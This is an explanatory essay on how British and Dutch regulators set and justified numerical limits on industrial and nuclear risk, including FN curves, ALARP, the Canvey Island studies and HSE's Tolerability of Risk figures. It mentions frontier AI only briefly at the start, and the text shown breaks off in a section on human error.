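# How tolerable-risk limits for industrial and nuclear hazards were justified to the public, and what follows for frontier AI

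## What a numerical risk limit says

A numerical risk limit is a published maximum for the probability that a hazardous activity will kill people. British and Dutch authorities have set such limits since the 1980s for nuclear power stations, chemical works and other dangerous plants. The limit is usually a probability per year, such as 1 in 10,000, either that one person who lives or works near the plant will be killed or that an accident will kill many people at once. Most of the British figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator of hazards at work, which also licensed nuclear sites at the time. Governments and companies now face similar questions about how much danger to the public from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) is too much, and who may decide.

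Probabilities of this size are hard to picture. Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* likens one in a million to about 30 seconds in a year. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) likens it to the chance of picking out one particular grain from a pound of sugar. Risk can also be expressed as lost life expectancy. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the loss as about one day for an extra yearly chance of death of 1 in a million, 117 days for 1 in 10,000, and a little over three years for 1 in 1,000.

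### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks, though everyday speech uses the two words interchangeably. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a hazard as the potential for harm that comes from a property of the thing itself, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a stated way. A tank of liquefied gas is a hazard wherever it stands, but the size of the risk depends on the valves, the staff and who lives downwind. The owner can therefore reduce the hazard by storing less gas or a safer substance, or keep the same hazard and reduce the risk by improving the storage.

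A risk estimate has to specify an event, its severity and its probability, and setting a numerical limit requires that someone can estimate all three, which is not always possible. A limit on probability is of little help when the probability is very uncertain. Drawing on his experience as an HSE official, Holmes explained in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* that the regulator then gives more weight to the consequences, and the distinction between hazard and risk begins to blur. He gave the example of work with genetically modified organisms, where HSE assumed a very high degree of risk and demanded stringent controls.

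### One plant, two kinds of risk

Suppose that a chemical works can have three accidents and no others. The plant and all its figures are invented.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 3 | 1 in 10,000 (0.0001) | 0.0003 |
| Explosion | 20 | 2 in 100,000 (0.00002) | 0.0004 |
| Toxic gas cloud | 200 | 1 in a million (0.000001) | 0.0002 |
| All three | | | 0.0009 |

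Individual risk is the yearly probability that the hazard kills one person in a stated position, such as a worker or a nearby resident. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies the frequency of each accident by the chance that it would kill that person, then adds the results. For a woman living at the fence, the fire cannot reach her, but the explosion would kill her one time in ten and the gas cloud one time in two. Her individual risk is 0.000002 a year from the explosion plus 0.0000005 from the cloud, which is 0.0000025, or 1 in 400,000. A man two kilometres away can be reached only by the cloud, which would kill him one time in a hundred, so his individual risk is 1 in 100 million a year.

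The definition specifies a "stated position" because risk depends on how exposed a person is to the hazard. HSE remarked that it would be meaningless to say the average Briton has a 1 in 20 million chance of dying while hang-gliding, because the relevant figure is the risk to people who hang-glide. Dutch practice for industrial sites, as TU Delft describes it, fixes the position by assuming an average, unprotected person who never leaves the spot. Individual risk then becomes a property of the place, and planners can draw it on a map as contours around the plant.

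Individual risk does not depend on how many neighbours there are. If a developer builds five hundred more houses by the fence, the woman's risk stays at 1 in 400,000, although the gas cloud would now kill far more people. HSE had the same problem with supermarkets near chemical plants. Each shopper is there so briefly that their individual risk is very small, but a major accident would be a disaster because the shop is full of people. The risk that a single event kills many people is called societal risk, and analysts usually give it as the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths.

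TU Delft illustrates the contrast with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a death through technical failure. A country with 1,000 such cars can expect one death a century, and a country with 10 million can expect 100 a year, though each driver's own risk is the same. The example shows how total deaths rise with the number of cars, but these deaths happen one at a time, so strictly they are not societal risk in the sense used in limits for industrial plants.

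### The FN curve and the limit line

An FN curve plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. In the invented plant, only the gas cloud kills more than 20 people, so F is 0.000001 a year for any N from 21 to 200. For N from 4 to 20, the explosion counts too, which raises F to 0.000021. For N from 1 to 3, all three accidents count, and F is 0.000121, or about 1 in 8,300. The curve therefore steps down to the right. Analysts use logarithmic scales on both axes because, on ordinary scales, the part of the curve for large, rare accidents would lie almost on the horizontal axis.

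Adding up the height of the staircase at every whole number from 1 to 200 gives the expected deaths, 0.0009 a year, or roughly one death in 1,100 years. But the sum doesn't show how those deaths are divided between small and large accidents. A plant whose only possible accident kills 900 people, with a frequency of 1 in a million a year, has the same expected deaths as a plant whose only possible accident kills a single worker, with a frequency of 9 in 10,000 a year, and both match the first plant. The calculation can't determine whether these three plants are equally bad.

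An FN limit line puts an answer to that question on the graph. It is a line that a plant's curve is not supposed to cross, and in the general form that TU Delft gives, it requires that

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

where C sets the height of the line (the highest frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death) and α sets its slope. With α = 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and the textbook calls this risk neutral. With α = 2 it must be a hundred times rarer, which the textbook calls risk averse. Here is the invented plant against two lines that both start at 1 in 1,000 (C = 0.001):

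| N | The plant: frequency of N or more deaths | Limit with slope 1 | Limit with slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000121 | 0.000333 | 0.000111 |
| 20 | 0.000021 | 0.00005 | 0.0000025 |
| 200 | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000000025 |

The plant passes the first test at every point but fails the second throughout, narrowly at 3 deaths, by a factor of about 8 at 20 deaths and by a factor of 40 at 200. Dutch authorities use the steeper line as a reference for industrial sites. The usual reason given for a steep slope is that the public minds one accident that kills a thousand people more than a thousand accidents that kill one person each. HSE's partial explanation was that a large accident raises questions of responsibility and public accountability that scattered deaths do not.

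A count of deaths also leaves out other kinds of harm. In 1992 HSE would have preferred to add the cost of the emergency, the loss of plant and land, and the shock to social and political life to the deaths, multiply each by its probability, and weigh the total against the benefits of the activity. It found no agreed way of valuing these things, so it used the chance of a given number of deaths instead. At that time "societal risk" meant all of this harm. By 2001 HSE had narrowed the term to multiple deaths in a single event, which is what an FN curve measures. It used "societal concerns" for the wider repercussions, including lost trust in regulators and government, and treated societal risk as one part of them.

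### Intolerable, tolerable, broadly acceptable

HSE draws two boundaries, which create three regions, whereas a single boundary would only sort plants into safe and unsafe. For individual risk, it set the upper boundary at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public, and the lower boundary at 1 in a million a year for both.

Above the upper boundary a risk is intolerable, and no ordinary benefit can justify it. The operator must reduce it whatever the cost, even if, as HSE put it in 1992, this "would put the employer out of business". Below the lower boundary a risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator need not ask for further reduction so long as the precautions stay in place. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The 1 in 400,000 risk to the woman at the fence falls in this region. A plant must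 meet the upper limit to be permitted at all, and the operator's duty to improve continues below it.

The regions rest on different moral ideas. One is what Holmes calls an equity criterion, by which everybody has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Another is a utility criterion, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. The upper boundary is based on equity, and the utility criterion mostly applies below it. HSE also applies a technology criterion, the standard of good current practice, in all three regions.

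HSE distinguished "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. Accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is", while tolerating it means living with it for the sake of a benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. In 2001 HSE added that tolerability refers to the willingness of "society as a whole" to live with the risk, and that not everyone need agree to have it imposed on them. A resident may thus object strongly to a plant whose risk is officially tolerable. Calling a risk tolerable is a claim about what a society is willing to live with, and the claim can be wrong.

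The framework is still in use. In June 2025 HSE was moving it from a 2001 document to web pages and reviewing the guidelines its inspectors use, but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

The condition on the middle region, ALARP for short, is much older than the limits. It is also a legal duty, whereas HSE described its numerical criteria for deaths as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

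The Coal Mines Act 1911 used the words "reasonably practicable", but their accepted meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a widow's claim that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The Act required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, the underground passages that miners use. An owner who broke this duty could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a legal-advice charity.

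Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble that the precaution would take. The law excuses him from taking it only if he proves "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The test deliberately favours safety, so a precaution is still compulsory when its burden is somewhat greater than its benefit. The court also held that the greater the risk, the less the cost counts, and HSE quotes this passage in its guidance.

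The case is a slightly awkward foundation because, as the trade magazine SHP points out, it was a personal-injury claim and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which HSE enforces partly through the criminal courts. But in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty’s Inspector of Factories*, decided by the House of Lords in 1990 under the 1974 Act, Lord Jauncey still weighed the likelihood of the risk against the means, including the cost, of eliminating it.

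Nobody has fixed how gross a disproportion has to be. In 1992 HSE described it as a multiplier that is applied to the value of the safety benefit and grows with the level of risk. The courts had never given it a value, and neither HSE nor the industries it regulated had asked them to, since both disliked regulation by arbitrary numbers.

The choice of multiplier greatly changes how much the owner of the invented plant would have to spend. Suppose better detectors would halve the frequency of the explosion, averting 0.0002 deaths a year, or 0.008 over a working life of 40 years. The Department of Transport then valued the prevention of one road death at £660,000, a figure that HSE treated as a minimum for other accidents. At that value the detectors are worth about £5,300. With a multiplier of three, the owner would have to install them if they cost up to about £16,000, and with a multiplier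 of ten, up to about £53,000. Including injuries and damage to property would raise all of these sums, and discounting future benefits would lower them. HSE thought the choice of multiplier usually mattered less in practice, because safety improvements tend to come in steps and at some point the next step is plainly excessive.

### Why a limit needs a justification

A rock climber takes a far greater risk than the woman at the fence, but nobody has to justify it to him because he chose it and gets the benefit. She may not have chosen her risk or benefit from it. HSE observed that once society regulates a hazard, the people who bear the risk no longer make the judgement themselves. The benefits may also go to others, as when a dam endangers the people just below it and serves people further away. Other choices reduce the danger now but leave more of it to a later generation. People demand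 that risks of this kind be very low compared with the ones they take for themselves.

According to TU Delft, a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences turned this demand into a formula. It proposed limiting individual risk to 1 in 10,000 a year multiplied by a "policy factor". The factor runs from 100 for mountaineering, which is voluntary and directly rewarding, down to 0.01 for a factory whose neighbours neither chose it nor gain from it. The formula gives an exact limit only after someone has chosen the factor.

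The same holds for every limit. An estimate that a plant will kill 0.0009 people a year on average can be right or wrong, but deciding whether that is too many is a different kind of judgement. Even the estimate may contain such judgements. HSE acknowledged in 2001 that many assessments need assumptions about the relative value of risks and benefits, and that people who do not share them may reject the result as invalid. Its example was the controversy over sinking the Brent Spar oil platform in the ocean. Holmes adds that the company's own assessment had found the potential environmental harm to be low. In 1992 HSE wrote that final judgements about tolerability "are not matters for experts alone" and belong to the people who have to bear the risks.

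An authority that publishes a limit therefore has to show its calculations and also provide what political theorists call legitimation. Here that means reasons and procedures that lead the people exposed to the risk to see the limit as rightful. Regulators have offered five grounds, often several at once. Some concern the figure itself, and others concern how it was adopted.

- Comparison with risks that people already bear. If workers in dangerous trades, or a town behind a flood barrier, live with a certain yearly chance of disaster, the regulator takes that level as evidence of what people will tolerate.
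- Endorsement by experts, for instance when a scientific or technical advisory committee reviews a figure and adopts it for its own work.
- Public examination. The regulator publishes its reasoning, invites comments, or defends the figure before a public inquiry.
- Adoption by elected bodies. Ministers or a parliament approve the level of risk or write it into law.
- A promise of continued reduction. The limit is only a ceiling, and the operator undertakes to push the risk further below it wherever that is reasonably practicable.

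## Canvey Island: one site's risk becomes a national reference point

The British figure of 1 in 5,000 a year for a major industrial accident comes from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. In the 1970s about 33,000 people lived there beside a British Gas terminal for liquefied natural gas and two tank farms for flammable liquids. The refineries and chemical works of Thurrock lay a few miles to the west. HSE published two studies of the combined risk, in 1978 and 1981. Its estimate for Canvey later became a benchmark for other ports, for roads and railways and, from 2001, for any major industrial site in the country.

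### A planning dispute

The studies grew out of residents' opposition to two oil refineries that Occidental and United Refineries had permission to build on the island. The residents' MP, Sir Bernard Braine, later told the Commons that Whitehall had ignored them until July 1974, when he held up the business of the House with what he called the longest back-bench speech for over a century (Hansard, 1978). Anthony Crosland, the environment secretary, responded with a public inquiry in early 1975 into whether to revoke United Refineries' permission. The inspector recommended revoking it. One of the assessors also wanted a study of the combined risks in the area, including the chance that a fire at one plant would start a fire at another, and the government postponed its decision on the refinery until it had that study.

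HSE started work in April 1976 and expected to finish that year, but the study took two years and cost £400,000. The Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority made the calculations (Nussey, Pantony and Smallwood, 1992, *Health and Safety Executive's Risk Assessment Tool RISKAT*). Chemical companies already used such methods for their own purposes, but Lees (1982) gives Canvey as the example of the methods entering the public domain in Britain. In February 1977, a minister would say only that the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, would consider publishing the report once it had received it (Hansard, 1977).

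### What the first report found

The investigators visited each plant, worked out what could go wrong, and estimated how likely each accident was and how many casualties it would cause. They also examined how dangerous cargoes were moved by road, rail, pipeline and river. HSE told them to err on the side of pessimism.

According to Braine's summary of the report, people in the area faced about three times the national risk from an industrial accident, and the gas terminal accounted for about a third of the total. None of the companies had systematically examined the few serious events that could hurt their neighbours. HSE wanted larger containment walls around the tanks, water sprays to dilute any escaping hydrogen fluoride, and ships to keep strictly to the 8-knot speed limit. British Gas agreed to empty a pipeline of liquefied petroleum gas. HSE expected the full set of improvements to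 cut the risk by half, and probably by three-quarters. If the owners made these improvements, it saw no need to close any existing plant. It also had no objection to the two refineries, provided the companies built them to its requirements.

The investigators defended these conclusions at a public meeting on Canvey six days after publication. Braine, who chaired it, reported that they failed to convince an audience of about a thousand. Three weeks later the district council declared that it opposed any refinery on the island and asked the environment secretary to revoke United Refineries' permission.

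In the Commons that August, Braine called the conclusion about the refineries "lunatic". HSE had told a community in danger that its risk could fall by half or more, and then that it could take on two new hazards. Guy Barnett, a junior environment minister, answered that HSE's conditions would greatly reduce the extra risk. The two men were using different baselines. An island with safer plants and two well-built refineries could still be much less dangerous than Canvey was in 1978, but it would be more dangerous than an island with safer plants and no refineries. The second comparison was the one that mattered to people who wanted the improvements whether or not the refineries were built.

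Braine also objected to averaging the risk across a study area nine miles long. He thought the families beside the gas terminal faced perhaps ten times the average risk. Barnett replied that the team had assessed five separate districts on Canvey itself, all fairly close to the plants. Braine asked why the report contained so little about evacuation, which would take hours because the island's two roads met at a single roundabout. He said the only advice for most of the accidents was to stay indoors and shut the windows.

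The existing plants kept running. In April 1979, according to Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979), the employment secretary, Albert Booth, said the government had reviewed safety on the island. He repeated HSE's view that no plant needed to close if the owners made the improvements. Of the two refinery projects, Occidental had already shelved its own for commercial reasons, and the environment secretary had decided to reopen the inquiry into the other.

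### A lower estimate in 1981

Before the second report came out, a minister said it would describe the changes made since 1978 (Hansard, 1981). It also recalculated the risks. Critics had questioned the first report's method and the size of its estimates, so HSE commissioned more work. This led to a revised method and risks that were "rather lower", according to GlobalSpec's summary of the appendix on the two reports in *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*.

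In its 1992 document on nuclear power stations, HSE put the chance of a major accident at Canvey capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. It credited safety improvements with reducing the risk to this level and did not mention the new method. Neither HSE's account nor GlobalSpec's shows how much of the fall came from safer plant and how much from recalculation, which would not have made anyone on Canvey safer. If the cut that HSE promised in 1978 accounted for the whole fall, and applied equally to this accident, the frequency would have started between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 1,250 a year.

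The difference also matters to anyone applying the figure elsewhere. Nussey and colleagues, who worked for HSE, noted that published failure rates for the same equipment can differ by a factor of ten or more. Suppose the true frequency at Canvey was 1 in 20,000 and cautious assumptions had raised the estimate to 1 in 5,000. A regulator who then held other sites to 1 in 5,000, using realistic estimates, would permit four times the risk that Canvey actually posed.

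### From 1,500 casualties to 50 deaths

The figure became a limit in 1991, in a study of dangerous cargoes on roads, on railways and in ports by the Health and Safety Commission's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances. The committee wanted benchmarks for existing risks to existing populations, to show where safety needed to improve. According to HSE's summary a year later, a sub-committee used the second Canvey report to set the just-tolerable level of societal risk at 1 in 5,000 a year for 500 deaths. It then drew a risk-neutral FN limit line, with a slope of 1, through this point.

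The sub-committee judged a port's risk intolerable if it lay above the Canvey line. Below the line, it set a "scrutiny level" in proportion to the tonnage of dangerous goods that a port handled. A port with a tenth of Canvey's tonnage would merit special study if its risk of 500 deaths approached 1 in 50,000, because it would then be as dangerous as Canvey for each tonne it handled. The sub-committee treated risks a thousand times lower than the Canvey line as negligible. It also applied the line to each major road or rail route, so that no community beside one would face a higher societal risk than Canvey did. For Britain as a whole, it multiplied Canvey's risk per tonne by the national tonnage, but could not decide whether the result marked an intolerable level for the country. HSE called the links between Canvey and some of these comparisons "rather tenuous".

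By the time of the transport study, the second Canvey report's 1,500 casualties had become 500 deaths. The two figures are consistent if about one casualty in three dies, though HSE's summary gives no such conversion. HSE's director general, John Rimington, seems to have read the first figure as deaths. The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* quotes him describing the Canvey accident as one that would kill 1,500 people, either at once or soon after.

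HSE made a larger change in 2001, when it proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should count as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This kept the 1991 frequency but applied it to 50 deaths instead of 500. For a limit line with slope 1, F(N) ≤ C/N, the change reduces C from 500/5,000 = 0.1 to 50/5,000 = 0.01.

| Highest tolerable frequency per year of | Line through the 1991 point | Line through the 2001 point |
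|---|---|---|
| 50 or more deaths | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1,500 or more deaths | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 150,000 |

The 2001 limit is therefore ten times stricter at every size of accident. Only a flat line would pass through both points, and it would set the same limit for an accident with 500 deaths as for one with 50.

Canvey itself could hardly have met the 2001 limit, which was one accident with 50 or more deaths in 5,000 years. If accidents with 500 or more deaths happen there once in 5,000 years, they alone bring the site up to the limit, and any risk of accidents with 50 to 499 deaths would put it over. Yet HSE presented the 2001 criterion as based on the risk that society had been prepared to tolerate at Canvey, and added that the Advisory Committee had endorsed the limit, although the limit the committee had used was for 500 deaths.

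HSE gave no reason in its 2001 document for the change from 500 to 50, but its other remarks suggest a possible one. In 1992 it wrote that society might reasonably demand less risk than at Canvey where it has some choice about accepting the hazard, and in 2001 it aimed the new criterion particularly at such cases. However, its example was a chemical works that continues to operate next to a housing estate, a situation similar to Canvey's.

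*Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), a paper from inside HSE, gives no explanation either. It calls the 50-death figure "indicative" and says that Britain still had no widely agreed criteria for societal risk. HSE estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major-hazard sites were above the limit. The paper describes work in response on assessing societal risk and on tighter control of new building around such sites, which suggests that HSE did not treat the figure as a limit that no plant may exceed.

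### Whether tolerating Canvey sets a standard

The argument from Canvey is that ministers judged the risk tolerable on society's behalf when they let the plants continue, because they had an expert account of the risk and the power to end it. By this reasoning, a similar risk elsewhere should also be tolerable, but a greater one should not.

The decision does not provide enough support for the last step. Keeping a site open implies that its risk was not too high, but not that a somewhat greater risk would have been. HSE wrote in 2001 that ministers had deemed the risk at Canvey "just tolerable" after the improvements, but it did not name a minister or quote a decision. Booth said in 1979 that no plant needed to close, which is equally compatible with an upper limit at Canvey's level and one several times higher.

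The decision also depended on the harm that closure would have done. Booth had stressed in 1978 that the plants formed a significant part of Britain's oil, gas and petrochemical industries, and that local people relied on them for work. Ministers tolerated the risk in view of these benefits, at a site where the tanks and houses already stood. Canvey's figure therefore sets no standard for a new plant, because the company proposing it can still choose another place or a safer design, and refusing permission does far less harm than closing a working plant.

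HSE reasons in much this way when it advises planning authorities. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little, so HSE advises against most new housing where a resident's yearly chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas exceeds 10 in a million. That is a tenth of the 1 in 10,000 limit on the yearly risk of death for members of the public. The test is stricter still because a dangerous dose would kill only the more susceptible people.

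HSE defended the transport study in 1992 on the grounds that the hazards at Canvey resembled those at the other ports and routes, and that the Canvey work had been examined in detail at public inquiries and debated by ministers and in Parliament. HSE also saw little sign of serious challenge to its criteria, except from industry over cost. The transport study dealt with existing risks to existing populations, so the objection about new plants applies to any wider use of the figure but not to the study itself.

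Most of the scrutiny concerned how dangerous Canvey was and what to do about it. The Commons debate of August 1978 was on a motion to adjourn for the summer, so MPs did not vote on any level of risk. It took place three years before the report from which the transport study took its limit, and nobody in it discussed whether Canvey should be the standard for Southampton or Hull. The absence of later protest is also weak evidence that people accepted the limit, unless those living near other ports knew that a committee had set it by reference to Canvey.

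Fairness is a better justification for the 1991 limit. If the government knowingly left one community with a certain risk, it can hardly ask another to bear more from the same kind of hazard. This argument makes Canvey's risk a ceiling for comparable existing sites without assuming that its residents had agreed to it, but it leaves open whether they should have had to bear it. In 1975, before HSE had calculated any of the risks, the inspector had sided with the residents over plants that were still only planned and recommended revoking the permission.

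## The Tolerability of Risk document: how the British figures were derived

HSE wrote its document on nuclear power stations at the request of a public inquiry, published it in 1988 and revised it in 1992. HSE took one comparison from Canvey, but drew its limits on individual risk from dangerous jobs, road deaths and accidents in the home. The 1992 text sets out the reasoning in about twenty-five short paragraphs, so readers can trace each number to its premises and see how far they support it.

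HSE began with a ladder of familiar risks, and each of its figures for individual risk sits on one of the rungs.

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's comparison | What HSE placed at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend | |
| 1 in 1,000 | High-risk groups in risky industries such as mining | Limit for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents, averaged over the population | Limit for the public |
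| 1 in 100,000 | Accidents at work in the safest parts of industry | Benchmark for new nuclear stations |
| 1 in a million | Gas fires and explosions at home | Broadly acceptable level |
| 1 in 10 million | Lightning | |

The risk levels are powers of ten, and the evidence is seldom good enough for anything finer. For the highest level, HSE took a figure of one death per 25,000 hours of climbing from a 1983 report by a Royal Society study group. Climbing for five hours every weekend comes to 260 hours a year, which gives an annual risk of death of about 1 in 100. But the data dated from 1961, and HSE noted that technical advances had since made the figure too high for anyone except solo climbers. The study group's work also influenced HSE's planning criteria, through an advisory committee that had quoted it. When expert bodies borrow from each other like this, their agreement is weaker evidence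 than if each had worked separately.

### Workers: 1 in 1,000

A roof fall can kill a coal miner at once, while the doses of radiation that nuclear workers receive slightly raise their chance of cancer decades later. To compare these risks, HSE averaged the extra cancer risk over the years of exposure. It assumed 5 fatal cancers per 100,000 people for each millisievert, the usual unit of radiation dose. (Natural sources give the average Briton about 2 millisieverts a year.) Average doses at nuclear installations ranged from 1 to 5 millisieverts a year, which gives a yearly risk of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000. The lower risk was about the average for manufacturing, and the higher was closer to that for metal manufacturing or mineral extraction.

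A few nuclear workers received nearly 15 millisieverts a year, the most that the National Radiological Protection Board thought anyone should regularly receive. By the same arithmetic, their risk was about 1 in 1,300. HSE compared them with offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofers. The statistics had gaps, but HSE judged that a risk of around 1 in 1,000 was the most that "substantial groups of workers" ordinarily accepted in any British industry. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced a higher risk. HSE therefore thought it reasonable to set the limit of tolerability at around 1 in 1,000.

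The result depends heavily on which workers HSE chose to count. If it had included fishermen and divers, the highest accepted risk would have been above 1 in 1,000. If it had used the average for a dangerous industry instead of the riskiest trades within it, the limit would have been nearer 1 in 4,000. HSE did not say how large a group must be to count as substantial.

In one respect the limit is stricter than the comparison suggests. A fatal cancer caused by radiation typically shortens life by about 15 years, and a fatal accident by about 35. Measured by years lost, a radiation risk of 1 in 1,000 is therefore equivalent to an accident risk of about 1 in 2,300. HSE knew of this bias but thought it was partly offset because nuclear workers also face some of the ordinary risks of industrial work.

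The law on radiation was looser than the new limit, since it still allowed a worker 50 millisieverts in any one year. A worker who received that dose every year would have run a risk of 1 in 400, on the Health and Safety Executive's (HSE's) figures. International experts had recently raised their estimates of the harm from radiation, and new British guidance in effect held doses to 20 millisieverts. HSE's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear plants* (1992), which its inspectors use to judge designs, adopted the same maximum. With a slightly lower cancer estimate for people of working age, that dose gives a risk of 1 in 1,250, just inside the new limit.

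Michael Barnes, the inspector at the Hinkley Point inquiry, had also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE would use this only as a check for managers, because an average depends on who is included. Suppose that 100 radiation workers each run a risk of 1 in 2,000. If the company adds 150 office staff who are never exposed, the average falls to 1 in 5,000, even though each radiation worker's risk is unchanged.

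### The public: ten times lower

HSE had two reasons for protecting the public more than workers. Workers know about the risk and "have some choices in the matter", whereas the public cannot choose whether to be exposed. The public also includes people who are especially susceptible to radiation. HSE went directly from these reasons to a figure. With the workers' limit at 1 in 1,000, it seemed clear that the public limit had to be at least ten times lower, and HSE set it at exactly ten times lower.

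Lack of choice and greater susceptibility are reasons for some reduction, but they would support a factor of five or a hundred just as well as a factor of ten. The phrase "at least ten times lower" also rules out anything above 1 in 10,000, but it doesn't explain why the limit was set at 1 in 10,000 rather than a lower figure.

The factor of ten may have come from the legal dose limits, which were 50 millisieverts for workers and 5 for the public, although the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) did not cite them as a reason. But HSE was already using a ratio of twenty in its assessment principles, which allowed 20 millisieverts for workers and 1 for the public, and in which it also put the risk from 1 millisievert a year at 1 in 20,000. A public limit based on that ratio would have been twice as strict as the one HSE chose.

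HSE then remarked that 1 in 10,000 was "as it happens" the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. The wording suggests that HSE had already chosen the figure and was using traffic deaths to check it. The check is weak because people use roads for their own purposes and can drive less, or more carefully. The neighbours of a plant also use the roads, so a plant at the limit would expose the average neighbour to a second risk as large as the traffic risk. HSE had warned earlier in the document that the same probability of death from two hazards does not mean the same thing to everyone.

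The limits can also be compared with ordinary mortality. In Britain at the time, a man of 40 had about a 1 in 600 chance of dying within the year, and a risk at the public limit would raise that by 6 per cent. A man of 20 had a chance of about 1 in 1,100. The public limit would raise it by 11 per cent and the limit for workers would more than double it, although a death from radiation would come much later.

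The limit also applies to each large plant separately, so a family living between two plants could face twice the limit without either operator exceeding it. In practice, the risks near nuclear stations were far lower. HSE estimated that most people near a station that met its design principles would face a risk at or near 1 in a million, counting both normal operation and accidents, and that a handful might face a risk a little above 1 in 100,000. HSE had taken 1 in 100,000 from Barnes as its benchmark for new nuclear stations. It justified the benchmark partly because a new station could achieve it, a reason unrelated to the risks people tolerate elsewhere.

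### One in a million

For the lower boundary, HSE looked for a risk so small that nobody changes their behaviour because of it. A yearly chance of death of 1 in a million is roughly the risk from electrocution at home, which killed about 40 people a year. HSE argued that such a risk adds very little to the ordinary dangers of life and does not worry people so long as they get some benefit and somebody maintains the precautions.

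The limit of 1 in a million a year is the best supported of the individual-risk figures. For a man of 40, the added risk is 0.06 per cent of his existing chance of dying that year, so it matters less whether he chose the hazard or was paid for it. But this argument covers only the risk to each individual. If a million people live with a risk of this size, one of them will die of it each year on average, and a cheap precaution that would save that person may still be worth taking. HSE seems to have been undecided about this. It described the lower boundary as the point where a risk becomes "truly negligible" compared with other risks, and later wrote that 1 in a million is "not altogether negligible".

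The Health and Safety Executive's assessment principles give a more administrative reason for having a lower boundary. They pair each limit with an "objective", a much lower level at which inspectors need not press for further improvement, because more study would take staff time better spent on other work. The operator must still reduce the risk further if it reasonably can. For members of the public in normal operation, the objective is 0.02 millisieverts a year, an annual risk of 1 in a million.

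The same level of risk for radiation workers would have meant a dose of 0.025 millisieverts a year. The inspectors judged that plants could not reasonably achieve a dose that low, so they based the objective on what the industry could do. They set it at 2 millisieverts, a risk of about 1 in 12,500, which is eighty times the level that HSE called broadly acceptable for any individual. Inspectors could stop pressing for further reductions once a plant met this objective.

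EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* later adopted design objectives for workers and the public that match the inspectors' own. The review is part of the safety case for the UK version of a new reactor, the EPR.

### Disasters: the Thames Barrier and Canvey

HSE had no everyday risk from which to derive a limit for disasters, so it picked a large accident as a reference point and compared it with other disasters that society takes precautions against. These were Canvey, at 1 in 5,000 a year, and the flooding of London. When the Greater London Council commissioned the Thames Barrier, it specified that the chance of a tide too high for the barrier should be less than 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE added that an aircraft crash killing 500 or more people in Britain had about the same estimated chance.

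HSE deduced from these "rough comparisons" that where society has little choice about a major risk, it requires the yearly chance to be below 1 in 1,000 and, if possible, below 1 in 5,000. A chance of 1 in 1,000 could "perhaps" be taken as the most that people would tolerate.

The barrier is an odd precedent for a power station because the tides are a natural danger, and 1 in 1,000 is the risk that remained after the authorities had spent public money to reduce it. Londoners who are content with that protection have not agreed to let somebody add a new danger of equal size. HSE's remark that society might demand less risk where it has some choice, as it does with nuclear power, partly answers this objection, but HSE did not say how much less.

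HSE also gave no number of deaths for a flood that overtops the barrier. A limit of 1 in 1,000 for "a major event" can't be drawn on an FN curve without specifying how many deaths make an event major. The estimates behind the comparisons were uncertain too. The aircraft estimate was scaled down from a very small number of crashes worldwide, and HSE warned that some of its figures for major events might be up to ten times too high because the analysts had been cautious.

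To bring reactors into the comparison, HSE had to decide what kind of nuclear accident would be as bad as the one at Canvey, with its 1,500 or more casualties. It settled on an accident that would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, immediately or eventually. The range is wide to allow for chance factors such as the weather. HSE noted that a nuclear accident could make land and buildings unusable for a long time, and that people may dread death from radiation more than other deaths. It also noted, as a consideration in the other direction, that most of the victims would die of cancer years later. It did not show how it had weighed these considerations.

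The Tolerability of Risk then estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would be about as likely as Canvey to cause hundreds of deaths. If the risk is spread evenly among them, each reactor has a yearly chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 of causing that many deaths.

### The allowance for human error

These frequencies are too low to observe, so engineers calculate them by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. In HSE's simplified example, the main pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. A pump failure without a shutdown therefore happens once in 10 million years.

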